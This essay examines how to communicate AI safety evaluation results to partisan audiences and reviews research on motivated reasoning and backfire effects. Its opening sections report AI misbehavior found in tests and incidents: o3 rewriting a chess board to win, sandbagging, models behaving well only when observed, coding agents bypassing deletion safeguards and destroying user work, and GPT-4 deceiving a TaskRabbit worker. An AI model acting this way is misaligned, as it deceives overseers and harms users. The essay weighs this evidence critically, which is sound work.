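# Communicating evidence of dangerous AI behavior to politically divided audiences

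## The problem of presenting evidence about dangerous AI to divided audiences

AI models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes behave in ways that worry their testers. Companies, government institutes and independent researchers have recorded models misleading users, helping with cyberattacks and working around limits set for them. They publish these findings so that lawmakers, executives and voters can act on them. But many of those readers belong to a political camp, and partisans sometimes judge a finding by which side it helps.

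Psychologists and political scientists have studied for decades how people's politics affect the way they judge evidence, mostly on subjects such as climate change, vaccines and gun control. It is unclear how much of their work applies to AI. The practical question is whether a tester can present a result in a way that makes people of opposing politics more likely to judge it on its merits. The answer depends partly on what the AI evidence shows and partly on why a person might reject it, and public debate tends not to separate the two.

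### What an evaluation produces

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. Developers or outside testers usually run it before or after release. The result is usually how often a named model did a certain thing in a scenario the testers set up, and seldom a verdict.

Researchers had language models play against Stockfish, a very strong chess program, in a setting where the models could also tamper with the game. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that OpenAI's model o3 attempted to rewrite the position on the board in 74 percent of games, compared with 8 percent for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model. Tampering was also more common when the researchers told a model that it could not win by normal play. The 74 percent figure therefore applies to one model in one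 set-up, and a headline such as "AI cheats at chess" omits how much the behavior varied with the model and its instructions.

How strongly a rate supports a claim of danger depends on the type of danger. For deception, the tester has to show that the model did not make a false statement by mistake or because it was told to, which is difficult. A model is "sandbagging" when it hides its abilities by underperforming on purpose. In the paper that coined the term, as Summerfield and colleagues describe it, researchers told a model to answer wrongly where a right answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did. That result is equally consistent with strategic concealment and with models' tendency to follow instructions.

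Showing that people could misuse an AI model to do harm doesn't require inferring the model's intentions, because the bad intention comes from a person. The tester has to show that the model really helps that person. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that drew on more than 100 experts, cites a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software, and it describes criminal groups and state-associated attackers already using such tools. For biological weapons, by contrast, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice. The precaution was sensible, but a hostile reader can fairly object that the tests did not show the models were dangerous in this way.

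Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop. No single test measures it, so researchers test for abilities and tendencies that would contribute to it. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 studies of eight such properties, including self-preservation, strategic deception and autonomous replication (a model making working copies of itself). They assessed whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property, and had results that would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall grade was "weakly plausible". This describes the strength of the evidence, though readers could easily mistake it for an estimate of the odds of loss of control. No study did well on whether its results would hold outside the laboratory,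 and perhaps none can for the most dangerous properties, since responsible researchers will not create the real danger to measure it. The grade also covers only systems available up to mid-2025, which are now well behind the best models.

### Staged tests, measured capabilities and real incidents

Quite different kinds of evidence can support claims about the same danger. In a staged test, researchers write a fictional situation and record what the model does in it. They usually want to measure a propensity, which Summerfield and colleagues define as the tendency to attempt an act, as opposed to the capability to carry it out. The fictional situation is the weak point of these tests. Many scenarios give the model two conflicting instructions, such as "finish the task at all costs" and "shut yourself down", and researchers count how often it follows the more alarming one. The critics suggest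 trying a harmless story instead, in which a model is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. If the model wavers, its behavior has the same form as in the alarming scenario, but nobody would consider it a threat to humanity.

Readers who object that a result came from "only a test" have a point, but tests can also make a model look safer than it is. According to Bengio and colleagues, models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use, so a model might behave well only when it is being observed. The studies that Uuk and colleagues graded leaned weakly against models having this kind of awareness of their own situation, but that judgment was the most sensitive to how strictly they scored.

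Capability tests record what a model can do when someone asks it to. The objection that the model was only acting out a fiction doesn't apply to them, because a working attack on a piece of software works whatever role the model was playing when it wrote it. But the tests don't show whether anyone will ask, or whether the skill will survive messy conditions. Bengio and colleagues call this last problem the "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in tests before release does not reliably predict usefulness or risk afterwards.

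*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) documents real incidents that researchers did not stage. It identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 from more than 183,000 posts on X that showed exchanges with AI systems. The incidents involved "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that the developers or users did not intend, or milder related behavior, such as ignoring an instruction. In one type of case, coding agents got around safeguards against deleting files, and users lost important work. None of the incidents was catastrophic. The monthly count rose 4.9-fold over the period while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so more talk about the subject probably does not explain the whole increase. But the count can't show how common incidents are relative to use, because it covers only what some X users chose to post, and nobody knows how many sessions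 passed without incident or how much the use of agents had grown by March.

Problems arise when people present behavior from an assisted test as something a model did on its own. One well-known example is the story that OpenAI's GPT-4 hired a worker through the site TaskRabbit and pretended to be blind so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out machines. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing, because the model could not browse the web. Anyone who learns those details after hearing the short version has a fair reason to trust the next story less, whatever their politics.

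### Motivated reasoning and loyalty to a group

Motivated reasoning is handling evidence in a way that leads to the conclusion one wants. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), the starting point for most later work, distinguishes two motives. People who want to be accurate use the methods of thought they consider most appropriate, but when they want a particular conclusion, they use whichever methods seem most likely to lead to it. They still want to feel objective, which limits them to conclusions they can support with reasons others would accept. Such reasons are easier to find when the evidence is ambiguous than when it is clear.

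Motivated reasoning can serve almost any wish and need not be political. A coffee drinker who looks for flaws in a study of coffee's harms is engaging in it. Identity-protective cognition is the narrower case in which people reason to keep their beliefs in line with those of a group they value. Mooney's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* reprints an account of the idea by Dan Kahan, the Yale law professor most closely associated with it. Kahan's example is a 1950s experiment in which students from two colleges watched film of a football game between their teams. Students from each college were more likely to find a referee's call correct when it favored their own side. Kahan's interpretation is that loyalty had shaped what they saw without their knowing it.

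Kahan's best-known argument is that it can be perfectly rational for an individual to share their group's beliefs, even mistaken ones. He set it out in a lecture at the University of Nottingham, published as the Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight*. Nothing an ordinary person does as a consumer or voter will noticeably alter the risk that climate change poses to anyone, so a mistaken belief about it has almost no consequences for that person. But a belief that offends friends, family or congregation may do them serious harm. Write *p* for the chance that one person's belief changes the outcome, *H* for the harm at stake and *c* for the social penalty for dissent. Believing accurately against the group is worthwhile for the individual only if *pH* is greater than *c*. *H* may be enormous, but *p* is so close to zero that *pH* is usually smaller than *c*. When everyone reasons this way,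 a society takes longer to agree on the best evidence, and all of its members bear the risk. Kahan calls this the tragedy of the science communications commons.

Kahan (2017) argues in *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition* that supplying better facts will not be enough, and that factual questions should be kept from becoming signs of group membership.

The argument has gaps, some of which Kahan points out. Even if people would benefit from conforming, that does not prove they conform for that reason, and he warns against the circular reasoning of treating a belief's usefulness as the only evidence that it served a purpose. Elsewhere on the Cultural Cognition Project's site, he concedes that few people think of themselves mainly in ideological terms, and he treats political outlook as a rough stand-in for the ties they do care about. The argument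 also applies only when a person's group cares what they believe. Most risks never divide the public in this way, and where a person's friends have no settled view of AI, *c* is close to zero and the person can follow the evidence with little social penalty. The argument also fits voters better than it fits a senator or the head of an AI company, whose beliefs can change the risk, though such people may also have more to lose by disagreeing with their group.

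### Four ways of turning down a result

Suppose a newspaper prints the chess figure and four readers are unmoved.

One reader doubts the source and wonders who ran the test and what they hoped to find. Her doubt need not be partisan. Summerfield and colleagues, who take the risks of AI seriously, observe that most papers on scheming come from a small, overlapping set of researchers in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. They add that concern about AI's risks can bias researchers as easily as anyone else.

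Another reader trusts the testers but doubts their inference. He has noticed that the chess researchers also counted some merely unexpected moves as hacks, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, when a bad move is the simpler explanation. Summerfield and colleagues make the same complaint, but they accept the claim about o3 because rewriting the board in 74 percent of games is hard to explain as bad chess. Accepting one part of a result and rejecting another, for reasons one can state, is a clear case of judging evidence on its merits.

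A third reader believes all of the evidence and still opposes a law on AI testing. Kahan argues in his lecture that facts do not settle what to do, because that depends on values, and reasonable people differ in theirs. A survey that asks only whether people support regulation will wrongly count this reader as unpersuaded by the evidence.

The last reader rejects the figure because accepting it would help the other party. He would have believed the same test if it had embarrassed his opponents. His stated reasons may not reveal this, since he will probably repeat the first two readers' objections and may well mean them. Kahan's lecture cites studies in which people more readily recognized a scientist as an expert when the scientist took their own group's side, so even what looks like doubt about the source can come from group loyalty.

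Researchers can test for this bias by keeping the evidence the same, changing which side it helps, and seeing whether people's judgment of it changes. But the results are hard to interpret because partisans mostly already believe what they want to be true, a problem that Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) discuss at length in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. A person who finds a study unconvincing may be protecting an allegiance, or may simply find it surprising given everything else they think they know. The paper describes one attempt to separate belief from preference, in which Celniker and Ditto asked people whether a policy worked and whether they supported it, then had them rate the methods of an invented study, with the results hidden from some. Both prior belief and preference contributed to the bias. Hutmacher and colleagues doubt that experiments can determine how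 much extra scrutiny an unwelcome finding may fairly receive, which is a question about standards of reasoning.

These distinctions matter because the remedies differ. An independent tester can help with doubts about the source, and a proper control condition can help with doubts about the inference. The reader who dislikes the policy does not need better evidence. A communicator who treats all four readers as blind partisans will annoy the three who are not and will overlook their valid objections.

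### How the experiments work, and why they are mostly American

Most research on persuasion relies on random assignment, in which chance decides who reads which message. The groups are then alike on average in age, party and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference in their answers to the message if it is larger than chance would produce. The average difference is the treatment effect. If 52 percent of those who read a note about the chess test call AI dangerous, compared with 47 percent of those who read about gardening, the effect is 5 percentage points.

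An average effect can hide a partisan split, such as a 10-point shift among Democrats and none among Republicans, and this split is what matters most for a divided audience. Detecting it reliably takes many more participants than measuring the average. It is also harder to interpret, because researchers cannot assign people to a party, and Democrats and Republicans differ in many other ways. If researchers compare enough subgroups, some difference will look striking by chance. To guard against this, they can preregister the study by publicly committing to their hypotheses and analysis before they collect data, so that readers can tell a planned test from a chance finding.

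These safeguards are relevant to three ideas that are common in advice to communicators but disputed by researchers. The first is motivated numeracy, the claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively to favor their own side. The second is the backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the belief it was meant to correct. The third is the consensus message, a statement of how many experts agree.

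Nearly all the experiments took place in the United States. One likely reason is that party loyalty is easy to see there on the subjects researchers picked. Gun control splits Americans along party lines, but Hutmacher and colleagues note that it is far less prominent and less polarized in many other countries. *Beliefs About COVID-19 in Canada, the United Kingdom, and the United States* (Pennycook, 2021) treats the pandemic as a kind of natural experiment, since culturally similar countries faced the same crisis without the seemingly extreme politicization found in the United States. Having two large parties also makes it simple to record which side a participant is on.

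The American focus is partly justified for AI, because American companies build most of the leading models and American politicians have the most direct power over them. But studies of Americans are a poor guide to how a Canadian or a German would respond to the same evidence. Even within the United States, most of the experiments concern subjects on which the parties were divided long before the research began, and how people respond to evidence on those subjects may not predict how they respond to evidence on a newer one.

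## The gun-control data experiment and its replications

The evidence for motivated numeracy comes mainly from one experiment, reported in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (circulated as a draft in 2013 and published in a journal in 2017). Kahan, Dawson and colleagues wanted to learn why Americans stay divided on questions such as gun control when good evidence is easy to find. If the cause is that people do not understand the evidence, partisans who are good with numbers should disagree less than others. The researchers expected numerate partisans to disagree more if the cause is identity-protective cognition, because they are better equipped to find support for what their group believes.

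AI evaluations consist largely of rates and comparisons, so if numerate readers are the most biased, a tester who explains the numbers more fully could divide the audience further.

### A table with a tempting wrong answer

The polling firm YouGov ran the experiment with 1,111 American adults in the spring of 2013. About 36 percent called themselves Democrats, 28 percent Republicans and 30 percent independents. The researchers combined party and ideology into a single scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican. They measured numeracy with nine problems, and the average participant solved 3.7. Some problems tested simple probability, and others had an obvious but wrong answer. In a problem of the second kind, used in a later replication, a farmer has 15 sheep and all but eight die. The obvious answer to how many are left is seven, but the correct answer is eight.

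Each participant then saw the results of one invented study. In the non-political version, medical researchers had tested a cream for skin rashes:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to say whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better or to get worse than people who did not. Most people take a shortcut with a table like this. They notice that 223 is much larger than 75, or that it is larger than 107, and conclude that the cream works. But more than twice as many patients used the cream as went without it, so the raw counts mislead. The right comparison is between proportions:

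- With the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 223 ÷ 298 = 74.8 percent got better.
- Without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 107 ÷ 128 = 83.6 percent got better.

So the patients who used the cream did worse. Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They swapped the two column headings for half of the participants, which reversed the right answer without changing any numbers.

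The political version used the same four numbers. The rows now showed cities that had banned carrying concealed handguns and cities that had not, and the columns counted the cities where crime had gone up or down. When the first column was headed "increase in crime", the shortcut suggested that the ban had increased crime, but the proportions showed that cities with a ban were less likely to see an increase. As before, swapping the headings reversed both answers.

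Random assignment therefore determined whether the right answer favored a participant's own side. A supporter of gun control who saw the "increase" heading first would dislike the shortcut's answer and have a reason to check the data again, while an opponent would like that answer and could accept it without checking.

### Results by party and numeracy

Fifty-nine percent of participants chose the wrong answer, which is worse than random guessing. In the skin-cream version, political party made no meaningful difference. Numeracy helped, though only the top tenth of scorers on numeracy reached 75 percent correct. In the gun-ban version, the top tenth reached 57 percent.

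The researchers used a statistical model to compare people who had solved three numeracy problems with people who had solved seven. Among the less numerate, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer if it favored their side than if it favored the other side. Among the more numerate, the gap was 45 points.

The partisan gap grew with numeracy because numeracy helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Numerate conservative Republicans did 21 points better than less numerate ones when the data showed that the ban increased crime, but only 3 points better when the data showed that it reduced crime. Numerate liberal Democrats did 32 points better than less numerate ones when the data showed that the ban reduced crime, and 11 points better when the data showed that it increased crime. The 3-point and 11-point differences were not statistically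 distinguishable from zero.

Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate partisans use their skill selectively, as one would expect if agreeing with one's group is rational for an individual. But the 20-point difference they estimated between the two gaps had a margin of error of 16 points, so the true difference could plausibly have been anywhere from 4 to 36 points.

The experiment also supports two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that partisans read data with bias, and the 25-point gap among the less numerate is evidence of this. The second, called "motivated numeracy", is that more numerate partisans are more biased. The replications have mostly supported the first claim but not the second.

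### The first failure to replicate, and the reply

In *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*, Ballarini and Sloman (2017) gave 76 Brown University undergraduates data problems on topics that included gun control, affirmative action and anti-bias training for police. The students showed bias in reading the political data, but the numerate ones were no more biased than the rest. Ballarini and Sloman described this as a failure to replicate Kahan's effect.

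Kahan objected in an email that the statistician Andrew Gelman reproduced on his blog in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018). Kahan complained that the Brown study had a much smaller sample, with less variation in numeracy and ideology, and that calling the result a failed replication was misleading.

The criticism of Ballarini and Sloman's study was justified. Only 55 students remained in the main analysis, and about 5 percent of the original 76 leaned Republican. The students averaged 6.25 out of nine on the numeracy test, so there were few with weak number skills to compare with the strong ones. Margins of error shrink with the square root of the number of observations. The 2013 experiment had 1,111 answers and a margin of error of 16 points on the key difference, so the students' 206 answers imply a margin of roughly 16 × √(1,111 ÷ 206), or 37 points. That is nearly twice the effect Ballarini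 and Sloman were looking for, and they acknowledged that their sample may have been too small.

Kahan and Ellen Peters, another author of the original study, also replied with new data. *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample* (Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) reports that they reran the experiment with 1,596 participants and found the same effect, but adds that a replication by a different laboratory would be more persuasive. Their reply amounted to a prediction that other researchers could test, which was that the effect should reappear in a large sample of Americans who varied enough in politics and numeracy.

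### What larger samples found

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) tested that prediction directly in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*. They recruited 2,355 American adults from AmeriSpeak, a panel randomly sampled to represent the national population. Before starting, they checked with one of the original authors that using this panel would resolve the earlier objections about representativeness. They preregistered the study and kept the original four numbers, but gave each participant one of five topics: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

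The partisan bias appeared again, with participants 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. The numeracy effect did not replicate, since greater numeracy improved accuracy by almost exactly the same amount whether the answer was welcome or unwelcome. On gun control, the original topic, the pattern leaned the other way, with a bias of about 19 points in the less numerate half and about 2 in the more numerate half, although the test of whether bias changed with numeracy was not statistically significant.

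This result largely refutes Kahan and Peters's defense. The sample was twice the size of the original, and one of the original authors had approved it, so having too few participants or the wrong kind cannot easily explain the null result. Tappin and Rand were not neutral, since they had criticized the theory before, but preregistration limits how much that could have shaped their analysis.

The results of the other large studies are less clear. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), by Emil Persson and colleagues, repeated the gun-control experiment with 3,000 participants in the United States. According to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), it found no general tendency for numeracy to increase ideological bias. Stagnaro and colleagues class its results as mixed.

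Chung, Govindan and Pechenkina (2022), in *The effect of incentives on motivated numeracy amidst COVID-19*, added a cash reward to the experiment. In May 2021 they showed 3,050 American adults a table about whether cities with mask mandates had more or fewer COVID-19 cases. Before showing the table, they offered about two thirds of the participants a dollar for the right answer. If partisans misread data only because they don't put enough effort into the arithmetic, payment should make them more accurate. The offer made no difference to accuracy overall, though a dollar is a small reward for a hard problem.

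The same study gives motivated numeracy some support. Among unpaid participants, the estimated bias was 4 points for the less numerate and 15 for the more numerate, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among paid participants, the estimates were roughly zero and 9, and that difference was significant, perhaps because the paid group was twice as large. It would be fairer to call these results mixed than to count the study among the failures to replicate, as Stagnaro and colleagues do.

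Unpaid participants showed no bias if they took the numeracy test before seeing the table, perhaps because doing arithmetic first put them in the habit of calculating. But Stagnaro's participants also took the numeracy test first, and they were still biased.

Evidence from outside the United States is thinner. Connor and colleagues asked 746 people, most of them British, to judge from data whether a stricter entry policy reduced radicalization among immigrants. Participants' views on hierarchy and individualism biased their reading of the data, but numeracy did not increase the bias. This is only weak evidence against an effect of numeracy, because the researchers had planned for 1,600 participants and had asked everyone to spend ten minutes researching the topic online first. They nonetheless report reproducing the "motivated numeracy effect", using the term for the bias alone, so readers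 who rely on the abstract could easily mistake the study for evidence that numeracy increases bias. Connor and colleagues also describe an Australian study of 504 people by Nurse and Grant that did find numeracy increased bias when the topic was climate change.

Two further American analyses produced opposite results. Yu and Opfer gave 1,000 adults either the skin-cream problem or the gun-ban problem. Numeracy did not increase bias when they sorted participants by party and ideology. In an unplanned second analysis, they sorted participants by what they already believed about the cream or the ban, and found that numeracy helped more with results that agreed with those beliefs. Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues (2023), in *A Replication of Ideological Asymmetries and the Determinants of Politically Motivated Reasoning*, reanalyzed a 2022 experiment by Guay and Johnston that used the same four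 numbers. They found that numeracy increased bias by party and by ideology, but not by position on the issue. A robust effect should not depend so heavily on how researchers define a participant's side.

Studies with other designs have not settled the matter. *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy* had people judge two invented studies with different outcomes. Participants' attitudes biased their judgments, but the data could not show whether numeracy strengthened or weakened that bias.

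Stagnaro and colleagues list one independent success, six failures and three mixed results. That tally is crude because it gives 55 students the same weight as thousands of adults. There is good evidence that partisans misread unwelcome data, but poor evidence that numerate partisans do it more. The bias is also probably smaller than the 45-point gap from 2013, even allowing for the different comparisons. The 2013 figure is for committed partisans compared with each other, while the 9.3 points is an average across everyone. A tester has little reason to fear that numerate readers will be the most partisan.

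### Whether selective checking is motivated reasoning

In *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?*, the philosophers Glüer-Pagin and Spectre (2024) argue that even if later studies find that numerate partisans are more biased, this would not support Kahan's theory. In his explanation, a participant first takes a shortcut and stops there if she likes the answer. Otherwise she has a reason to do the arithmetic, which numerate people more often get right.

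Kahan defines politically motivated reasoning as giving evidence more or less weight according to whether it suits one's group. But the participant who did the arithmetic weighed the evidence correctly, even though loyalty motivated her to work it out. The participant who stopped early took a common shortcut and did no further reasoning that loyalty could distort. On this account, numeracy increases polarization only because numerate people are better at arithmetic.

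Glüer-Pagin and Spectre also find a gap in the explanation. Numerate people do the arithmetic for the skin cream, where nothing threatens them, so the absence of a threat cannot explain why they would skip it for the gun ban. They may skip it because they fear what they would find, but that would be avoiding a calculation rather than doing a biased one.

The criticism succeeds against Kahan's own definition, but it is weaker against Kunda's broader account, which covers how people choose methods as well as how they weigh evidence. Someone who checks only the bad news will end up with biased beliefs even if every check is honest, and most people would call that motivated reasoning.

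The distinction is still useful in practice, because a reader who stops too early may only need someone else to do the calculation. Yu and Opfer tried this by drawing the same numbers as shaded lines of equal length, so participants could see the proportions. Accuracy rose from 43 to 56 percent. The lines helped as much with the skin cream as with the gun ban, which suggests they made the problem easier for everyone and did not specifically counter partisanship.

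Ballarini and Sloman had some of their students choose between competing interpretations of the data, including the correct one, before answering. The numerate students' bias fell from 25 points to 3. Less numerate students also became less biased, but they gave fewer right answers than before, so this was hardly an improvement. With so few students, these figures are only suggestive. Lindholm, Isohanni and Svenson reported in a 2023 poster, *Motivated Numeracy*, that bias dropped significantly when they simplified the problem. They have continued this work with colleagues in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025).

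Most of the errors in these experiments came from the difficulty of the table, so someone reporting an AI test should print the proportions and the comparison rather than leave readers to work them out from raw counts. This takes almost no effort, though it will not persuade a reader who understands the result and rejects it anyway.

### When distrust looks like bias

Partisans could also respond differently to the same evidence without trying to protect their beliefs or their group. James Druckman and Mary McGrath made this argument about climate opinion in 2019. Two people who both want the truth will draw different conclusions from a report if one trusts its source and the other does not. If trust in the source differs by party, the result will look like partisan bias.

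Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the argument precise. Let *M* be the claim that an AI model hides its misconduct, and let *R* be the appearance of a report saying so. The probability of *M* after reading the report is:

P(*M* given *R*) = P(*M*) × P(*R* if *M* is true) ÷ [P(*M*) × P(*R* if *M* is true) + P(not *M*) × P(*R* if *M* is false)]

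Two readers both start by giving *M* a probability of 0.3. The first trusts the testers. She thinks the report would appear with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false:

(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.79

The second reader agrees that the report would appear with probability 0.9 if the claim were true. But he believes these testers find something alarming in nearly every model they examine, so he gives it a probability of 0.8 even if the claim is false:

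(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.33

Neither reader has made a mistake in reasoning. The first thinks the report is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and the second thinks it is only about 1.1 times as likely. One of them may be wrong about the testers' record, but that would be a mistake of fact.

The second reader would fail what Kahan has called the best test for motivated reasoning, which is to reverse the result. Suppose the testers always publish either an alarming report or a reassuring one. The reader then expects a reassuring report with probability 0.1 if the model hides misconduct and 0.2 if it does not. After reading one, his estimate that the model hides misconduct falls from 0.3 to 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.14), or about 0.18. That is a change of 12 points, compared with only 3 for the alarming report. To an experimenter, he would appear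 to accept good news about AI and dismiss bad news, when he is only treating the source as prone to alarm.

Distrust explains some experiments better than others, and it explains the gun-control results poorly because participants had to say what the table showed, whether or not they believed it. Their prior beliefs are a more likely cause, since people tend to check a result that surprises them. There is a hint of this in the original data, where participants with average politics were 26 points more likely to find the right answer when the table showed that the ban increased crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and they suggested that many people of all political outlooks expected a gun ban to fail. In Yu and Opfer's study, prior beliefs interacted with numeracy in the same way for the skin cream, on which no party has a position.

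Prior belief does not seem to explain everything, however. After Stagnaro and colleagues adjusted for participants' measured beliefs about each policy, politics still made a difference of about 8 points. Some of that remainder could also be prior belief, since survey questions measure beliefs only roughly. But the adjustment could also hide some of the effect of group loyalty. Kahan argues that this loyalty shapes both people's prior beliefs and how they weigh new evidence. If so, adjusting for prior belief also removes some of the influence of loyalty. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre note that other researchers have called this problem a catch-22 for the whole field.

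In *Bayesian or biased?*, Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020) measured people's beliefs before and after new information and compared the change with what Bayes' rule required. People who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the Bayesian answer, which is further evidence against the idea that reasoning skill mainly serves partisanship. But the method works only when the experimenter knows how reliable the information is. Readers of a real AI evaluation have to judge its reliability for themselves, and that judgment is what they disagree about.

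### Why the remedy depends on the explanation

If the second reader's only objection is that he distrusts the testers, they could commit in advance to publishing whatever they find, release the tests that models passed, and invite a known skeptic to rerun the alarming one. Suppose this convinces him that the probability of a false alarm is 0.2, not 0.8. The same report now raises his estimate to 0.27 ÷ (0.27 + 0.14), or about 0.66, without an appeal to his politics or a messenger from his party.

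These measures would do little to persuade a reader who rejects the report because accepting it would hurt his standing with his friends. If the testers answer his objection about false alarms, he will find another, because how reliable he thinks they are depends on what they conclude. More evidence of the same kind may only give him more to dispute. He needs a way to accept the result without seeming to side with his opponents.

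Both explanations can be true of the same person, because a suspicion that began as group loyalty may later have gained real support from a tester's record. A communicator cannot tell from the experiments which kind of skeptic they are facing, but one wrong guess does more harm than the other. Improving the safeguards still produces a better test even if the skeptic turns out to be protecting his group, whereas dismissing an honest doubter only adds to his distrust. So it makes sense to address doubts about the source first, and to ask skeptics what result, from whom, would change their minds. A skeptic who distrusts the source should be able to answer, and should change his mind when that evidence arrives.

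## The Iraq weapons correction experiment and the backfire effect

A reader who rejects a report out of party loyalty might argue against it so hard that he ends up surer of his old view. If this backfire effect were common, testers would have a reason to withhold alarming results from the people most likely to resent them. Most of the fear of it goes back to one experiment with college students, in Nyhan and Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010).

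### A news story with and without a correction

In the fall of 2005, the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler recruited 130 undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest. Each student read a mock Associated Press story about a campaign speech by President George W. Bush. The story included a real quotation from Bush about the risk that Saddam Hussein would pass weapons to terrorists. The quotation could easily leave a reader thinking that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

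For some students, chosen at random, the story continued with a correction. It said the CIA had released a report concluding that Iraq had no stockpiles of such weapons when the United States invaded in 2003, and no program under way to make them. All the students then rated, on a five-point scale, their agreement with the claim that Iraq had an active weapons program and large stockpiles just before the invasion, but Saddam had hidden or destroyed the weapons before American forces arrived.

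Among conservatives, 32 percent of those who read the uncorrected story agreed, compared with 64 percent of those who read the correction. Among everyone else, 22 percent agreed without the correction and 13 percent with it.

Nyhan and Reifler thought the conservatives had mentally argued against the correction. Someone who responds to an unwelcome fact by recalling reasons to doubt it may end up with more arguments for the old belief in mind than before. The researchers doubted that distrust of the press alone explained the result, because a student who distrusted the story could have ignored the correction.

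The sample included only 33 conservatives. If about half of them read the correction, the margin of error on the 32-point difference is also about 32 points. In the researchers' main analysis, which used the full five-point scale and all 130 students, the effect was statistically significant, but its size was very uncertain.

The statement that students rated was also poor because it combined several claims. The correction told students that Saddam had decided in the 1990s to destroy his known chemical weapons. A student who believed this might agree more readily with a sentence saying that Saddam had hidden or destroyed his weapons, and the researchers would have recorded that as a backfire. This makes the result harder to interpret, though it does not explain why only conservatives moved in this direction.

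### The items that did not backfire

Nyhan and Reifler ran more experiments with 197 students in the spring of 2006. They repeated the Iraq test with a shorter correction and a simpler statement that left out the part about hiding or destroying weapons. This time the correction made conservatives less likely to believe that Iraq had the weapons. The researchers suggested that the result might have changed because Republicans nationally were giving up the belief by then, because conservatives had come to care less about the war, or because the simpler wording left less to argue with. The correction seemed to fail among conservatives who called Iraq the country's most important problem, but there were only eight of them, and the researchers had not planned the comparison.

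A second correction, about taxes, also backfired. Bush had said that his tax cuts helped increase government revenue. The correction was that revenue had fallen from $2 trillion in 2000 to $1.8 trillion in 2003. Among the 60 conservatives, 36 percent of those who did not see the correction agreed with Bush's claim, compared with 67 percent of those who saw it.

The stem cell experiment tested a belief more common among liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. He had limited only federal funding for it. Learning this made centrists and conservatives less likely to believe in a ban. It did not significantly change what liberals believed, so there was no backfire effect. A fifth experiment, on a claim in Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11* about the motive for the war in Afghanistan, had no significant results and appears only in a footnote.

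Backfire occurred in two of the five experiments, both times among conservatives, and one of those results disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. They concluded only that corrections may fail and can sometimes make matters worse, but many people took the paper to mean much more. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, complains that others cited it as proof that all corrections are counterproductive, or that backfire is the main reason false beliefs last.

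### The death penalty study of 1979

The Iraq result was easy to believe partly because it seemed to extend a famous earlier finding. In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave students who supported or opposed the death penalty mixed evidence on whether executions deter crime. Guess and Coppock (2018) note in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* that, on average, supporters reported becoming more favorable to the death penalty and opponents reported becoming less so, a pattern known as attitude polarization.

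This is weaker evidence for backfire than it looks. The study recorded how students said their attitudes had changed after reading evidence on both sides. It did not test whether unwelcome evidence alone would move their attitudes in the opposite direction. A supporter who found the favorable research more convincing could become more supportive even if the unfavorable research had not backfired. The study also had only one condition, so the researchers could not compare these students with others who had read something else.

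### Fifty-two issues and almost no backfire

Wood and Porter (2017), two political scientists who expected to find backfire, ran the first large test of it in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*. They showed more than 10,100 people misleading statements by politicians, with or without corrections, on 52 issues chosen because they seemed likely to provoke a reaction. None of the corrections reliably backfired. According to *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), an account of the study on the psychology blog Mind Hacks, corrections produced a significant shift toward the facts on 85 percent of issues among liberals, 96 percent among moderates and 83 percent among conservatives.

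An earlier draft from 2016 covered 36 issues and reported a backfire effect on only one, Iraq's weapons. In an interview with Poynter (2016), a journalism institute, Thomas Wood said that he and Ethan Porter could reproduce the effect with a convoluted survey question but not with a simpler one. This supports the suspicion that the wording produced at least some of the original result.

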